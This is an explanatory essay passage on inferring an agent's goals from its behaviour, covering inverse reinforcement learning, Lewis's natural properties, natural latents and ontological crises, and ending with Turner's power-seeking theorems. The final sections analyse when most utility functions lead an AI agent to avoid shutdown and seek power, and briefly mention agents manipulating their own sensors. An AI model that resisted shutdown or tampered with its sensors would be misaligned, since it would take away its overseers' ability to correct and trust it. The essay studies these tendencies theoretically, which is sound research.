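Much recent work on inferring goals assumes a particular planner. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025) presents a method for robots that learn from a few demonstrations. The method represents a person's intention as a short Python program, which can include subgoals, their order and physical constraints. It looks for the program that would have led a planner with limited abilities to act as the person did. Because the method models those limits, an imperfect demonstration need not be evidence against the right intention. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) also drops the assumption that the demonstrator acts optimally, and works with the set of rewards that remain possible.

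Even a known planner leaves some ambiguity. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) identifies exactly how much for agents that prefer higher rewards but also keep their choices somewhat random. If the environment is fixed, two reward functions lead to the same behaviour when they differ only in situations that never arise, or by a change known as potential shaping. To make such a change, we assign a number ψ to each state at each time, with 0 at the end, and add

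ψ(current state) − expected ψ(next state)

to the reward for each step. Over a whole run, the expected additions cancel except for ψ at the start, which the agent can't affect.

A simplicity prior could pick the shortest of these reward functions. But the choice matters if the agent moves to an environment where its actions have different effects, since the additions may no longer cancel. Observing the agent in several environments helps with this. The survey *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a 2022 proof that, if the environments differ enough in how actions lead to new states, the inferred reward will carry over to new environments even when we can't identify it completely. These extra observations don't solve Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, because their observer already knows what the person would do in every situation.

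Other agents make inference harder. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) studies how to infer the reward of a player who responds to another player's policy. Observing one pair of policies may not be enough to identify that reward, or even to find another reward that leads to roughly the same responses to other policies. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) lists vague goals and uncertainty as further difficulties for methods that use only behaviour.

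We may be unable to predict an agent in a new situation even if we know its utility function and it is perfectly rational. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, give the example of a medical AI system that chooses between two treatments. It knows how each one affects patients, including their blood pressure, and it maximizes the average outcome. Now suppose it has to treat people who also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure at one level. Two models of the body fit everything the system has seen but give different success rates for these patients:

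| Model of the body | Treatment 0 | Treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 20% | 80% |
| Second | 80% | 40% |

The system will pick treatment 1 if it has learned the first model and treatment 0 if it has learned the second. Its past behaviour doesn't show which model it has learned, so we can't rule out either choice.

Bellot and colleagues show that an observer can rule out at least one decision in cases like this exactly when some other decision is better under every model that fits the data. This tends to be easier when the new conditions were already common in training, because the models can then differ less. If most of the system's earlier patients had happened to have the blood pressure that the drug produces, its past choices would have been a better guide.

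## Coherence relative to natural categories

Yudkowsky's pizza diner makes circular trades only because we class the first and last slices together as "mushroom pizza". The axioms don't require that category. With stranger categories the same trades are consistent, even if those categories don't refer to the waiter or to what the diner turned down.

### Mushroom before noon, onion after

In the 1950s the philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue" for things that are green if examined before a certain date and blue otherwise. Every green emerald examined before that date is also grue, but the two words lead to different predictions about emeralds first examined later.

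We can invent pizza toppings in the same way. Let a slice be "mushion" if it has mushroom on it before noon or onion on it after noon, and "onroom" if it has onion before noon or mushroom after. Suppose the diner makes two swaps before noon and one after:

| Time | Choice in ordinary words | The same choice in odd words |
|---|---|---|
| Before noon | Pineapple over mushroom | Pineapple over mushion |
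| Before noon | Onion over pineapple | Onroom over pineapple |
| After noon | Mushroom over onion | Onroom over mushion |

The ordinary words give a cycle, while the odd words give the ranking onroom > pineapple > mushion.

The reverse can also happen. A second diner likes mushroom best, then pineapple, then onion. Offered the same pairs at the same times, this diner takes mushion over pineapple, pineapple over onroom, and onroom over mushion, which is a cycle.

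We can't rule out the odd words on the grounds that their definitions mention the time, because which definitions mention it depends on the words we start with. Somebody who grew up with the odd words would define "mushroom" as mushion before noon and onroom after. Goodman made the same point about grue.

Each vocabulary rules out two of the eight possible patterns of choice, but not the same two, so "this diner maximizes utility over toppings" has as much empirical content in one as in the other. If we may choose the vocabulary after seeing the choices, all eight patterns are consistent with utility maximization. Extra offers don't help much. If the first diner also takes mushroom over onion at a quarter to twelve, mushion no longer fits the choices, but a category that switches a little earlier does.

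Broome's rule would exclude mushion because the clock striking twelve is no reason to change one's mind about mushrooms. Applying the rule therefore requires a judgement about reasons. Lewis's notion of natural properties seemed to offer a way to avoid that judgement.

### Lewis on perverse interpretations

David Lewis held that some properties, which he called natural, make the things that share them genuinely alike. Having a certain electric charge is a perfectly natural property, being green is less natural, and being grue is less natural still. In *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983), he argued that without these differences in naturalness there would be no fact about what anybody believes or wants.

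In this argument, an interpretation of a person assigns each possible world a probability, which represents their beliefs, and a value, which represents their desires. The interpretation fits if the person's action maximizes expected value whatever evidence they receive. If the person's evidence and behaviour are the same in two worlds, giving each world the other's probability and value produces an interpretation that fits equally well.

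Schwarz (2006), in *Lewisian Meaning without Naturalness*, has an example in which Mary orders mushroom soup. In one world the soup is ordinary. In another, it turns into a kangaroo whenever nobody is looking. With some made-up numbers, the swap looks like this:

| World | Sensible interpretation | Perverse interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary soup | Probability 99%, value 10 | Probability 1%, value 0 |
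| Kangaroo soup | Probability 1%, value 0 | Probability 99%, value 10 |

The expected value of ordering is 9.9 under both interpretations. On the second, Mary wants kangaroo soup and confidently expects to get it. Its mistake about her beliefs offsets its mistake about her desires, so no behavior of hers could distinguish the two interpretations.

Lewis concluded that the right interpretation of a person must also be charitable, attributing attitudes that would be reasonable for someone who had lived that person's life. Charity includes a presumption in favour of natural properties. For example, we should interpret someone as wanting a long life, rather than as wanting a long life if they weren't born on a Monday and a life lasting an even number of weeks if they were.

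Evidence can override the presumption. Saul Kripke invented quaddition, an operation that gives the same answers as addition for small numbers but always gives 5 when either number is too large. Lewis thought that a person doing sums intends to add unless something positively favours quaddition, such as a decision to use it to tease philosophers. Similarly, a diner could want onroom, but we would need evidence of this, such as a plan made at breakfast to switch toppings at noon.

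In Mary's case, the presumption selects between interpretations that predict the same behaviour, so it doesn't rule any behaviour out. It can in the diner's case, where no ranking of ordinary toppings fits. There we must attribute to the diner either circular tastes in ordinary toppings or consistent tastes in odd ones. Elliott, in *Radical Misinterpretation*, stresses that Lewis expected people to be only roughly rational, so we may conclude that the diner is inconsistent. But we have no formula for how much inconsistency we should accept to keep the natural categories.

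### The saucer of mud

In other works, Lewis used the example of wanting a saucer of mud, from Elizabeth Anscombe's book *Intention*. Mary's order also fits the hypothesis that she wants a saucer of mud and believes that ordering mushroom soup will get her one. In *Reduction of Mind*, Lewis (1994) says that our everyday understanding of people limits which basic desires they can have, and that it rules out a basic desire for a saucer of mud.

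Schwarz objects that mud is hardly less natural than mushroom soup. We reject the mud hypothesis because we assume that other people want roughly what we want. Schwarz would keep specific assumptions like this one but thinks we could do without a general preference for natural properties. *The Saucer of mud, The Kudzu vine and the uxorious cheetah* (2005) adds that Anscombe was defending the old idea that whoever wants something sees some good in it. So the example still depends on reasons, which the appeal to natural properties was supposed to avoid. The example also helps little with an AI system, since we can't assume that the system's basic desires resemble ours.

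Schwarz also doubts that there are many perverse interpretations to exclude. In a blog post, *Lewis on Indeterminacy and Meaning Constraints*, he points out that Lewis's theory interprets a mental state by what it does in everyone who could have it, not only in Mary. Some of these possible people would be in circumstances where the difference between green and grue would affect what they do. This would help exclude interpretations that involve mushion, because we can observe what people do after noon, but it seems to help less with those that involve a kangaroo that exists only while nobody is looking.

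### Whose categories count?

Lewis thought that physics would discover the perfectly natural properties. Other properties are less natural the longer it takes to define them in terms of the perfectly natural ones. Measuring naturalness this way amounts to choosing a language for measuring description length, which simplicity priors left open. Williams (2011), in *Lewis on Reference and Eligibility*, notes that a list of properties isn't a language. We also need logical vocabulary and a way to measure the length of a definition, and there are several options for both.

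Physics seems to be the wrong source of categories for describing what people want. A definition of "mushroom" in terms of charge and mass would be enormously long. The number of electrons in the kitchen would be much easier to define in those terms, but it would be absurd to prefer interpretations on which diners care about that number.

In *The Role of Naturalness in Lewis's Theory of Meaning*, Weatherson separates two roles that Lewis gave to natural properties: appearing in the laws of nature, and supporting generalizations from examples, as when we see many green emeralds and expect the next one to be green. Colours fit the second role well but the first badly. The property of being an electron fits the first well but the second badly, because we can't easily generalize from one electron to another unless we already know that electrons are a natural kind. Weatherson argues that the second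 role is the one that matters for interpreting people, since charity is about what it would be reasonable for them to think.

This is more plausible, but it makes the categories depend on a standard of good reasoning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Properties* describes a view on which the world itself contains no such standard, and we merely project our own concerns onto it. If that is right, an agent with very different concerns could be consistent in its own categories but look incoherent in ours.

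Natural properties may also fail at their original task. Drobňák (2021), in *Lewisian Naturalness and a new Sceptical Challenge*, reports Williams's argument that in some worlds much like ours, the best interpretation by Lewis's standards would be in terms of arithmetic.

### Natural latents

Another approach is to look for categories that any good model of the same environment would contain. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about what they will observe but may explain it using different latents, which are variables that nobody observes directly.

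For example, suppose a bag contains four kinds of coin, which land heads 10%, 30%, 70% and 90% of the time. Somebody draws one coin and flips it 1,000 times on Monday and 1,000 times on Tuesday. A latent is natural if it satisfies both mediation and redundancy. It satisfies mediation if, once we know it, Monday's flips don't help us predict Tuesday's. It satisfies redundancy if we can work it out from either day's flips alone.

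| Latent | Mediation | Redundancy |
|---|---|---|
| Which kind of coin it is | Yes | Yes, almost certainly |
| Whether the coin favours heads | No, since 900 heads on Monday still suggests about 900 on Tuesday, not 700 | Yes, almost certainly |
| The exact number of heads on Monday | Yes | No, since Tuesday's flips give only a rough idea of it |

The kind of coin is therefore a natural latent, at least approximately. (A 30% coin could land heads 700 times, but the theorems still hold with small errors.) A natural latent doesn't always exist. With only one flip a day, for example, there would be none, because one flip isn't enough to tell which kind of coin it was.

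The first theorem is that any latent that satisfies mediation determines every latent that satisfies redundancy. Suppose Bob's latent satisfies mediation but doesn't determine whether the coin favours heads or tails. Monday's and Tuesday's flips are independent given Bob's latent, so Monday's would sometimes come from a coin that favours heads when Tuesday's come from one that favours tails. This can't happen because the same coin is flipped on both days, so Bob's latent must determine which side the coin favours.

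Wentworth and Lorell illustrate this with a coin whose chance of heads could be anything from 0 to 1. That chance satisfies mediation. The majority side in a batch of flips nearly satisfies redundancy, because two batches of 1,000 flips have different majorities only about 2% of the time. The theorem then implies that the coin's chance of heads nearly determines the majority side.

The second theorem is about translation. Alice wants a guarantee that she could calculate her latent from Bob's, whichever latent he happens to use. It assumes that Alice and Bob

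- make the same predictions about the flips,
- agree on how to divide the flips into two parts, and
- each use a latent that satisfies mediation.

Under these assumptions, Alice has her guarantee if and only if her latent is natural. The "if" half follows from the first theorem. The "only if" half holds because Bob could use the complete list of either Monday's or Tuesday's flips as his latent, since both lists satisfy mediation. Alice must therefore be able to calculate her latent from either list, which is what redundancy requires. If Bob's latent is natural too, he can also calculate his from hers.

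This gives us a reason to prefer "mushroom" to "mushion" that doesn't depend on which words we grew up with. Suppose somebody looks at a slice in a closed box at eleven and again at one. Either look reveals a fact that holds at both times, which we describe by saying the slice has mushroom on it. Somebody who used the odd words would have to say that the slice changes from mushion to onroom at noon. Both descriptions refer to the same latent, which links the morning's mushroom with the afternoon's.

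However, the theorems are about models of the world, not desires. An agent could recognize mushrooms as well as we do and still want them only before noon. To rule that out, we would have to assume that its utility depends only on the topping. Translation may also be possible in only one direction. If Bob cares about the exact number of heads on Monday, Alice can't express his preference in terms of the kind of coin.

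Wentworth and Lorell mention evidence that minds share many categories. Babies learn new words from a handful of examples, so they must already have most of the possible meanings in place, and different neural networks seem to develop similar internal representations. This evidence makes it more likely that we could understand an AI system's model of the world, but it doesn't settle whether the system's preferences use the same categories.

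### Coherence over resources

Wentworth has also suggested that we can find the relevant categories by asking which nearby things make a difference far away. In a real-time strategy game, players build, move and destroy units all over the map. An hour later, hardly any of those details matter, but the amount of wood and gold each player had still does, because it determined what they could build next.

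Most things an agent can change nearby have little effect on anything distant in space or time. This proposal defines resources as the few that have a substantial effect. Agents that want to control distant things will compete for the same resources even if their goals have nothing else in common. We can identify these resources by studying the environment, without knowing what any agent wants.

We can use a restriction on the domain of preferences to decide when two outcomes count as the same. If a player cares only about the distant future, and the distant future depends only on the player's stocks of wood and gold, then two situations with the same stocks are equally good for the player. Suppose the player trades 3 units of wood for 1 of gold in the north of the map, and 1 of gold for 2 of wood in the south. Together, the trades leave the player with the same amount of gold and one less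 unit of wood. The first trade makes sense only if a unit of gold is worth at least 3 of wood, and the second only if it is worth at most 2.

Enjoyment of trading can't excuse the player's choices, because we assumed that they care only about distant results. Keeping accounts in a currency that means gold before noon and wood afterwards can't excuse them either, because two stockpiles that allow the same futures still do so whatever the player calls them.

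For this reason, Wentworth considers coherence over resources more informative than coherence over arbitrary outcomes. In a rough sketch of a theorem, an agent makes decisions in several settings that affect one another only through a few resources. The agent keeps as much freedom as possible in the other settings by wasting no resources in any one of them. The rates at which it exchanges resources then show how much it values control in each setting, and these values work much like a utility function.

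This approach doesn't require finding the player's categories, but it needs two other assumptions. First, the agent cares mainly about distant things, because a player who gives away gold to keep a promise may look wasteful without being inconsistent. Second, we know which things are resources in the agent's circumstances. For somebody alone in another star system, money is useless, but the time they have left to live is still a resource.

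### When an agent's model changes

Even an agent with sensible categories may have to replace them when it learns more about the world. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, imagines an agent that knows only classical physics and aims to keep a region at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts a quantum model in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, so its utility function no longer specifies which states are good.

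De Blanc proposes to translate each state of the new model into the old one. The translation can be uncertain, so each new state s gets a probability φ(o|s) of corresponding to each old state o. The new utility function is then the expected value of the old one:

U_new(s) = Σ φ(o|s) · U_old(o), summed over all old states o.

A program finds φ by searching for a pair of translations, one in each direction, that let each model simulate the other as closely as possible. It translates a state into the other model, computes the result of an action there, translates that result back, and compares it with the first model's direct prediction. It also checks that both models predict the same observations. The search doesn't use the names of the states, so renaming them can't change the result.

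In de Blanc's example, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four positions and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere in between. Then it discovers that the corridor has five positions. The best translation from ten runs of the search was:

| New position | Corresponding old position |
|---|---|
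| 1 (left end) | 1 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with probabilities of about one half each |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 |

The old utilities were 0, 0, 0 and 1, so the new ones are 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1, and the agent still heads for the right-hand end. If it had instead valued the four positions at 0, 1, 2 and 3, the new values would be about 0, 1, 1.5, 2 and 3, which also seems reasonable. But if it had wanted to stand in old position 2 and nowhere else, new position 2 would be worth 1 and new position 3 about one half. It is less obvious that the agent should be half satisfied in new position 3.

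De Blanc calls the method ad hoc. It applies only to finite-state models that share the same sensors and actions, and it would take too much computation for large models. The search also found several different translations that it couldn't improve by small changes, so the result can depend on where the search starts.

An agent could avoid the problem by having preferences only about its own observations, since the set of possible observations doesn't change when its model does. De Blanc rejects this because people build agents to change the world, and an agent with such preferences might manipulate its sensors instead. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) also discusses agents that delude themselves in this way, and proposes defining utility over an agent's learned model of its environment. A designer who writes down such a function in advance has to assume something about what the learned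 model will contain.

Natural latents could help with de Blanc's temperature example. Temperature is one of Wentworth and Lorell's standard examples. We can work out the temperature of a gas at equilibrium from any large part of it, and once we know the temperature, knowing about one part doesn't help us predict another. If the quantum model makes nearly the same predictions about the gas and also explains why its parts are correlated, the agent can calculate the temperature from the new model and keep its goal. The theorem doesn't cover the corridor, where the agent changes its predictions as well as its explanation.

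### Utility for propositions

De Blanc's agent needs a utility for every state of its model. In the 1960s the philosopher Richard Jeffrey developed a theory without this requirement, and the mathematician Ethan Bolker supplied its axioms. In Jeffrey–Bolker theory, utilities belong to propositions, such as "this slice has mushroom on it". A proposition's utility is the average utility of the ways in which it could be true, weighted by how likely each would be if the proposition were true:

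U(A) = P(B | A)·U(A and B) + P(not B | A)·U(A and not B).

For example, suppose a diner doesn't know what time it is and considers the following four possibilities equally likely:

| | Before noon | After noon |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 4 | 8 |
| Onion | 6 | 2 |

"Mushroom" then has a utility of 6 and "onion" has 4. "Mushion" has 3, the average of 4 and 2, and "onroom" has 7. The diner has preferences in both vocabularies, and they don't conflict.

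The theory restricts how an agent's preferences in different categories fit together, without favouring natural categories. For example, the diner can't rank mushion above both mushroom before noon and onion after noon, or below both.

If the diner looks at a clock, these averages change. Before noon the diner takes onion (6 against 4), and after noon the diner takes mushroom (8 against 2). An observer who thinks only about toppings will see a reversal. Bolker's axioms imply that we can always divide a possible proposition into more specific ones, so there is no final list of complete outcomes that covers everything the diner might care about. We therefore still have to say in advance which distinctions matter, as with Broome's justifiers.

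The advantage comes when the agent's categories change. Suppose an agent gives the proposition "I am in the second position" a utility of 1, then learns that this position consists of two smaller ones, which it considers equally likely. If it still gives the second position as a whole a utility of 1, the utilities of the two smaller positions must average 1. They could be 2 and 0, or 5 and −3. The old utility constrains the new ones but doesn't determine them, and the agent didn't need to foresee the discovery.

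Preferences also reveal less in this theory than in von Neumann and Morgenstern's. These two agents could have exactly the same preferences:

| | Probability of A | Utility of A | Probability of not-A | Utility of not-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First agent | 50% | 1 | 50% | −1 |
| Second agent | 75% | 2/3 | 25% | −2 |

Both rank every proposition the same way, given matching changes to all the more specific propositions. As with Mary's soup, a difference in beliefs makes up for a difference in desires.

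### Categories that come from goals

All these proposals assume we could identify an agent's categories before we know what the agent wants. Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025), in *Goals and the Structure of Experience*, suggest that the categories come from the agent's goals. They draw on the seventh-century Buddhist philosopher Dharmakīrti, who held that we group objects as cups because they serve our purpose of drinking, not because they are fundamentally alike.

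In their theory, a goal is a ranking of probability distributions over action-observation histories. Distributions that the goal ranks equally form a "telic state", from the Greek for an end or purpose. For somebody who only wants to walk to the park, all the routes there belong to one state. If the same person also wants coffee on the way, the routes that pass a favourite café form one state and the remaining routes another. Similarly, a rat groups its paths through a maze differently when it is hungry than when it is thirsty.

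If we need to know an agent's goals to find the natural categories, we can't first choose neutral categories and then test whether the goals are consistent. Utility theory can't be used to detect cyclic preferences either, because it assumes that the agent already has a ranking. When preferences are defined over action-observation histories, every policy maximizes some utility function.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, similarly conclude that no observer can measure goal-directedness objectively. They imagine a mouse that ends up in a black hole whichever way it moves. Whether the mouse counts as pursuing the black hole depends on whether we model its possible moves as making a difference. They also ask whether a mouse that runs toward some cheese wants that piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry.

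These examples show that goals affect which differences an agent pays attention to, but not that every category depends on a goal. Walkers with different aims can agree about which routes pass the café, and someone who isn't thirsty can still recognize a cup. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem shows how such agreement is possible without a shared goal. But the theorem starts from observations that both agents predict, and the agents' goals can influence which observations those are. In another of Amir and colleagues' examples, someone crossing a busy road needs to know about the pedestrian signal, while someone hailing a taxi needs to know which cars are taxis and whether they are free.

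An observer can avoid some of the circularity by first finding out which differences an agent notices and then testing its choices. For instance, we could ask people who have walked to the park which routes had a café. Someone who only wanted to get there may not remember. If that person then prefers the first route to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first, we can't plausibly explain the cycle by saying they cared about the cafés.

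## How the domain of utility decides whether power-seeking follows

The domain of a utility function affects how many of the possible utility functions favour each action, as well as which behaviour they rule out. A choice of domain can therefore make an action likely without making any other action impossible. Whether most goals would lead an AI system to seek power depends on this choice.

### Counting relabelled goals

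Until about a decade ago, people mostly defended instrumental convergence with examples, such as an AI system that can't make paperclips if somebody switches it off. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019; published in 2021) replaced the examples with a way of counting goals. Alex Turner led the work, and his co-authors included Rohin Shah, who had argued that coherence doesn't imply goal-directed behaviour.

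Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, illustrate the method with a simplified version of the video game Pac-Man. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost kills him. If he goes right, he can go on to eat either a cherry or an apple. Suppose the three outcomes have utilities of 10, 5 and 0 in some order:

| Death | Cherry | Apple | Best first move |
|---|---|---|---|
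| 10 | 5 | 0 | Left |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Left |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Right |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Right |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Right |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Right |

These six utility functions form an orbit, the set of all utility functions we can get from one by rearranging its values among the outcomes. Going right is best for four of the six. Any three different numbers would give the same result.

Ties change the proportions, but in every orbit at least twice as many versions still strictly favour going right as strictly favour going left. For example, if one outcome has utility 0 and the other two have 1, there are only three versions. Pac-Man should go right if death has utility 0 and is indifferent between the two moves otherwise, so no version strictly favours going left.

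The proof matches each version of a utility function that favours death with two that favour going right, one made by swapping the utilities of death and the cherry, the other by swapping those of death and the apple. These swaps never produce the same version twice. Turner and Tadepalli prove that whenever n swaps work like this, at least n times as many versions favour the larger set of outcomes as favour the smaller one.

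They also show that the agent needn't maximize utility, as long as relabelling the outcomes redirects its choices in the same way, a property they call retargetability. An agent that picks one of the three outcomes at random meets this condition trivially, since it survives two thirds of the time whatever its utility function is. An agent that always goes left doesn't meet it, because changing its utility function never changes its choice.

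The same counting would show that most utility functions favour something other than the cherry. That result has nothing to do with power, because no single move keeps both death and the apple available, whereas going right lets Pac-Man choose between the two fruits later.

### Power as average achievable value

Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. In their model, an agent moves between finitely many states and earns a reward R(s) whenever it is in state s. Let V*(s, γ) be the highest expected total it can earn from s onwards with discount factor γ, and let D be a probability distribution over reward functions. Then

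POWER_D(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ · E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)],

where E is the average over reward functions drawn from D. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent can't change where it already is. The factor (1 − γ)/γ turns the total into an average per step, which doesn't grow without limit as γ approaches 1.

For example, suppose the reward in each state is an independent random number between 0 and 1. An agent that is permanently switched off stays in one state, so its power is 1/2, the average of one such number. An agent that can move between two states, and stay in either, has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers. In the three-state world, where the agent could go to any state and stay there, every state has a power of 3/4.

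These figures depend on D. If D put all its probability on a reward of 1 when the agent is switched off and 0 otherwise, being switched off would give the agent as much power as possible. Turner and colleagues therefore count relabelled versions again, this time relabelling the whole distribution. They write f ≥_most g if, in every orbit, at least as many versions of D make f larger than g as make f smaller than g. "Most" therefore means at least half, excluding ties.

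### Two theorems about keeping options open

Each policy the agent could follow from state s leads it to spend a certain amount of discounted time in each state. Call these amounts the policy's visit pattern, and let F(s) be the set of visit patterns available from s. F(s) contains a copy of F(s′) if we can swap states in pairs so that every pattern in F(s′) becomes one in F(s). Here are two of the theorems, both of which hold for every discount factor.

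1. States with more options tend to have more power. If F(s) contains a copy of F(s′), then POWER_D(s, γ) ≥_most POWER_D(s′, γ).
2. Keeping options open tends to be optimal. Let P_D(s, a, γ) be the probability that action a is optimal in state s for a reward function drawn from D. If the patterns available after a contain a copy of those available after a′, and the agent can reach the states that follow only by choosing a or a′ now, then P_D(s, a, γ) ≥_most P_D(s, a′, γ).

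For example, suppose an agent must choose between two rooms and can't leave the one it enters. Each room has two spots. In the right-hand room it can stay in either spot, while in the left-hand room it can stay in one but must leave the other after one step. Everything it can do on the left has a counterpart on the right, where it can also stay in the other spot. With random rewards and γ = 0.9, its power is about 0.59 in the left-hand spot where it can stay and 0.67 in either right-hand spot. Excluding ties, at least half of the versions of any reward function favour going right.

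Exact copies like this are rare. Turner and colleagues' main result therefore concerns agents that maximize their average reward over unlimited time. Rewards along the way don't affect that average, so we need to compare only the states or cycles where the agent can end up. If it can settle in any of three or more states, then for any one of them, most reward functions favour ending up somewhere else.

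This applies to a robot standing still in the middle of a room as well as to one that is switched off. But a robot can pass through the middle of the room on its way somewhere else. If it can never leave the off state, it has to avoid being switched off.

Moving to a state with more power isn't always optimal for most reward functions, because power also depends on how large the rewards are. Turner and colleagues give an example in which moving to the more powerful state is suboptimal for most reward functions. This can't happen when the agent must commit to one of two separate sets of final states and one set contains a copy of the other.

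### One image in three domains

Turner later extended the counting to agents that can't see the full state and to utility functions that aren't sums of rewards. The following example is a small version of one of Turner's.

An agent looks at an image of four white pixels. At each of three steps it flips one pixel, from white to black or back. If it flips pixel 1 first, the image freezes and its later actions have no effect. If it flips pixel 2 first, it keeps control. (Pixels 3 and 4 are also safe, but comparing two first moves is enough.)

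Suppose the outcomes are observation histories. After flipping pixel 2, the agent has four options at each of the two remaining steps, so 4 × 4 = 16 different sequences of images are possible. After flipping pixel 1, only one sequence is possible. If all 17 sequences have different utilities, each has the highest utility in the same number of relabelled versions of the utility function. Flipping pixel 2 is therefore better in 16/17 of them.

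Now suppose utility depends only on the final image and a light that shows whether it is frozen. After three flips, the number of black pixels must be odd, which leaves 8 of the 16 possible images. An agent that flips pixel 2 first can produce seven of them. It can't produce the image in which only pixels 1, 3 and 4 are black, because that would take four more flips and it has only two left. Flipping pixel 1 first still leads to only one outcome, so pixel 2 is better in 7/8 of the versions.

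The light makes a difference. The frozen image has only pixel 1 black, and an agent that flips pixel 2 first can still produce that image by flipping pixel 2 back and then flipping pixel 1. So if frozen and live copies of an image count as the same outcome, flipping pixel 2 first is never worse.

Finally, suppose the outcomes are action-observation histories. After the image freezes, the agent can still choose which pixel to try to flip. These choices don't change the screen, but they are now part of the outcome, so there are 16 histories after either first move. We can pair each history that starts with pixel 1 with the one that starts with pixel 2 and continues with the same actions. Swapping the utilities within every pair turns a function that favours pixel 1 into one that favours pixel 2, and vice versa, so exactly half of the versions favour each pixel.

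| What the utility function ranks | Outcomes after pixel 2 and pixel 1, three steps | Share favouring pixel 2 | Outcomes after pixel 2 and pixel 1, ten steps | Share favouring pixel 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observation histories | 16 and 1 | 94% | 262,144 and 1 | 99.9996% |
| Final images | 7 and 1 | 87.5% | 8 and 1 | 89% |
| Action-observation histories | 16 and 16 | 50% | 262,144 and 262,144 | 50% |

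In the four-pixel example, Turner counts 16 final images after pixel 2, for a share of 16/17. But if the agent flips exactly one pixel at every step, the number of black pixels after all 50 steps is always even, so only eight images are possible and the share is 8/9. Turner's count would be right if the agent could also leave the image unchanged at a step.

Losing only some control has a weaker effect. If flipping pixel 1 first restricts the agent to pixels 1 and 2 from then on, it can still produce four of the observation histories in the three-step example. The best of the 20 histories then comes after flipping pixel 2 first in 16 of 20 cases, or 80%.

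Adding detail to the outcomes can raise or lower the share, because the share depends on how many different outcomes each first move leaves open. If we record the intermediate images as well as the final one, the number of outcomes after pixel 2 rises from 7 to 16, but there is still only one after pixel 1. If we then record the actions too, the number after pixel 1 also rises to 16.

These shares also don't measure empirical content. The claim that the agent maximizes some utility function over observation histories rules out no policy here. While the image is live, the agent's observations reveal all its actions, so Shah's recipe works, and once the image is frozen, every action is equally good. But only one relabelled version in 17 favours freezing the image, so if we consider all of these versions equally likely, we can still confidently predict that the agent won't freeze it.

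A chess experiment by Beal and Smith shows a similar effect. They gave a chess program random scores for positions and had it play against itself, looking different numbers of moves ahead. The versions that looked further ahead consistently won, even though the scores had nothing to do with chess. A program that looks only one move ahead compares one random number per move, so it has no tendency to keep options open. One that looks further is more likely to find an extreme score after a move that leads to many positions, so it tends to give its own pieces more freedom to move, which is usually an advantage in chess.

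### Why additive rewards weaken the effect

With ten steps, there are 262,144 observation histories after pixel 2, and an unrestricted utility function can give each of them any value. If the utility is a sum of rewards for individual images, we can't vary these values separately, because changing the reward for one image changes the utility of every history that contains it.

Turner considers an agent that keeps its final image forever and maximizes its average reward. The rewards for earlier images don't affect that average, so the agent wants the final image with the highest reward. There are eight possible final images after pixel 2 and one after pixel 1, so 8/9 of reward functions favour pixel 2. Adding more steps doesn't raise that share.

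Whether power-seeking follows also depends on how much the agent values later rewards. If it cares only about the next image, it compares one live image with one frozen image, so half of the relabelled reward functions favour freezing, even though the agent will have no control afterwards.

Other restrictions on the utility function can change the share again. If the agent's utility depends only on whether the light indicates "live" or "frozen", freezing and staying live each lead to one outcome, and again half of the versions favour freezing. If utility depends only on the number of black pixels after three steps, freezing leads to one black pixel and staying live can lead to either one or three, so staying live is never worse.

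We also have to check that swapping the values of outcomes gives a utility function the agent could have. Suppose the agent's utility is some number w times the number of black pixels. If we swap the values of an image with one black pixel and an image with three, the result doesn't have this form unless w is zero. Turner therefore counts only utility functions in a plausible set, and the proof works only if the swaps it uses stay within that set. Describing outcomes by their features can strengthen the tendency to seek power, weaken it or make the theorem inapplicable.

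Chance can have the same result. Suppose flipping pixel 2 first also turns on a lamp in a colour chosen at random from three, while flipping pixel 1 first turns it on in a colour chosen at random from two. Each plan after flipping pixel 2 first now leads to a lottery over three histories, and each plan after flipping pixel 1 first leads to a lottery over two. Relabelling the histories can't turn one kind of lottery into the other, so the theorem gives no count.

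### When the agent's actions leave a record

We can turn action-observation histories into observation histories by adding a display to the corner of the image showing which pixel the agent last tried to flip. If the display works even when the image is frozen, the agent has 16 observation histories after either first move. The tendency to keep control then disappears, although the agent's control over the four pixels hasn't changed.

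Reversible dynamics do the same if the agent can see the whole state and its different actions always have different effects. A utility function over final states can then reward any sequence of actions, as with language models and perfect logbooks. But if the agent sees only part of the state, different sequences may look the same to it, and the tendency can remain.

One critic thought this was a problem for the whole approach. We can add a log of the agent's actions to any environment without changing anything else. If most goals lead an agent to avoid shutdown, it seems odd that adding a log nobody reads would change that.

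In reply, Turner distinguishes two ways to choose a goal at random. If we choose a random reward function for the original environment and then add the log, the reward doesn't depend on the log, and most such functions still favour avoiding shutdown. If we choose a random reward for every combination of world and log, most reward functions depend heavily on the log's contents, and this tendency disappears. Turner also points out that this second result requires the log to keep recording the agent's choices even after the agent has been blown up. A security camera wouldn't do that, so avoiding destruction would still keep more outcomes available.

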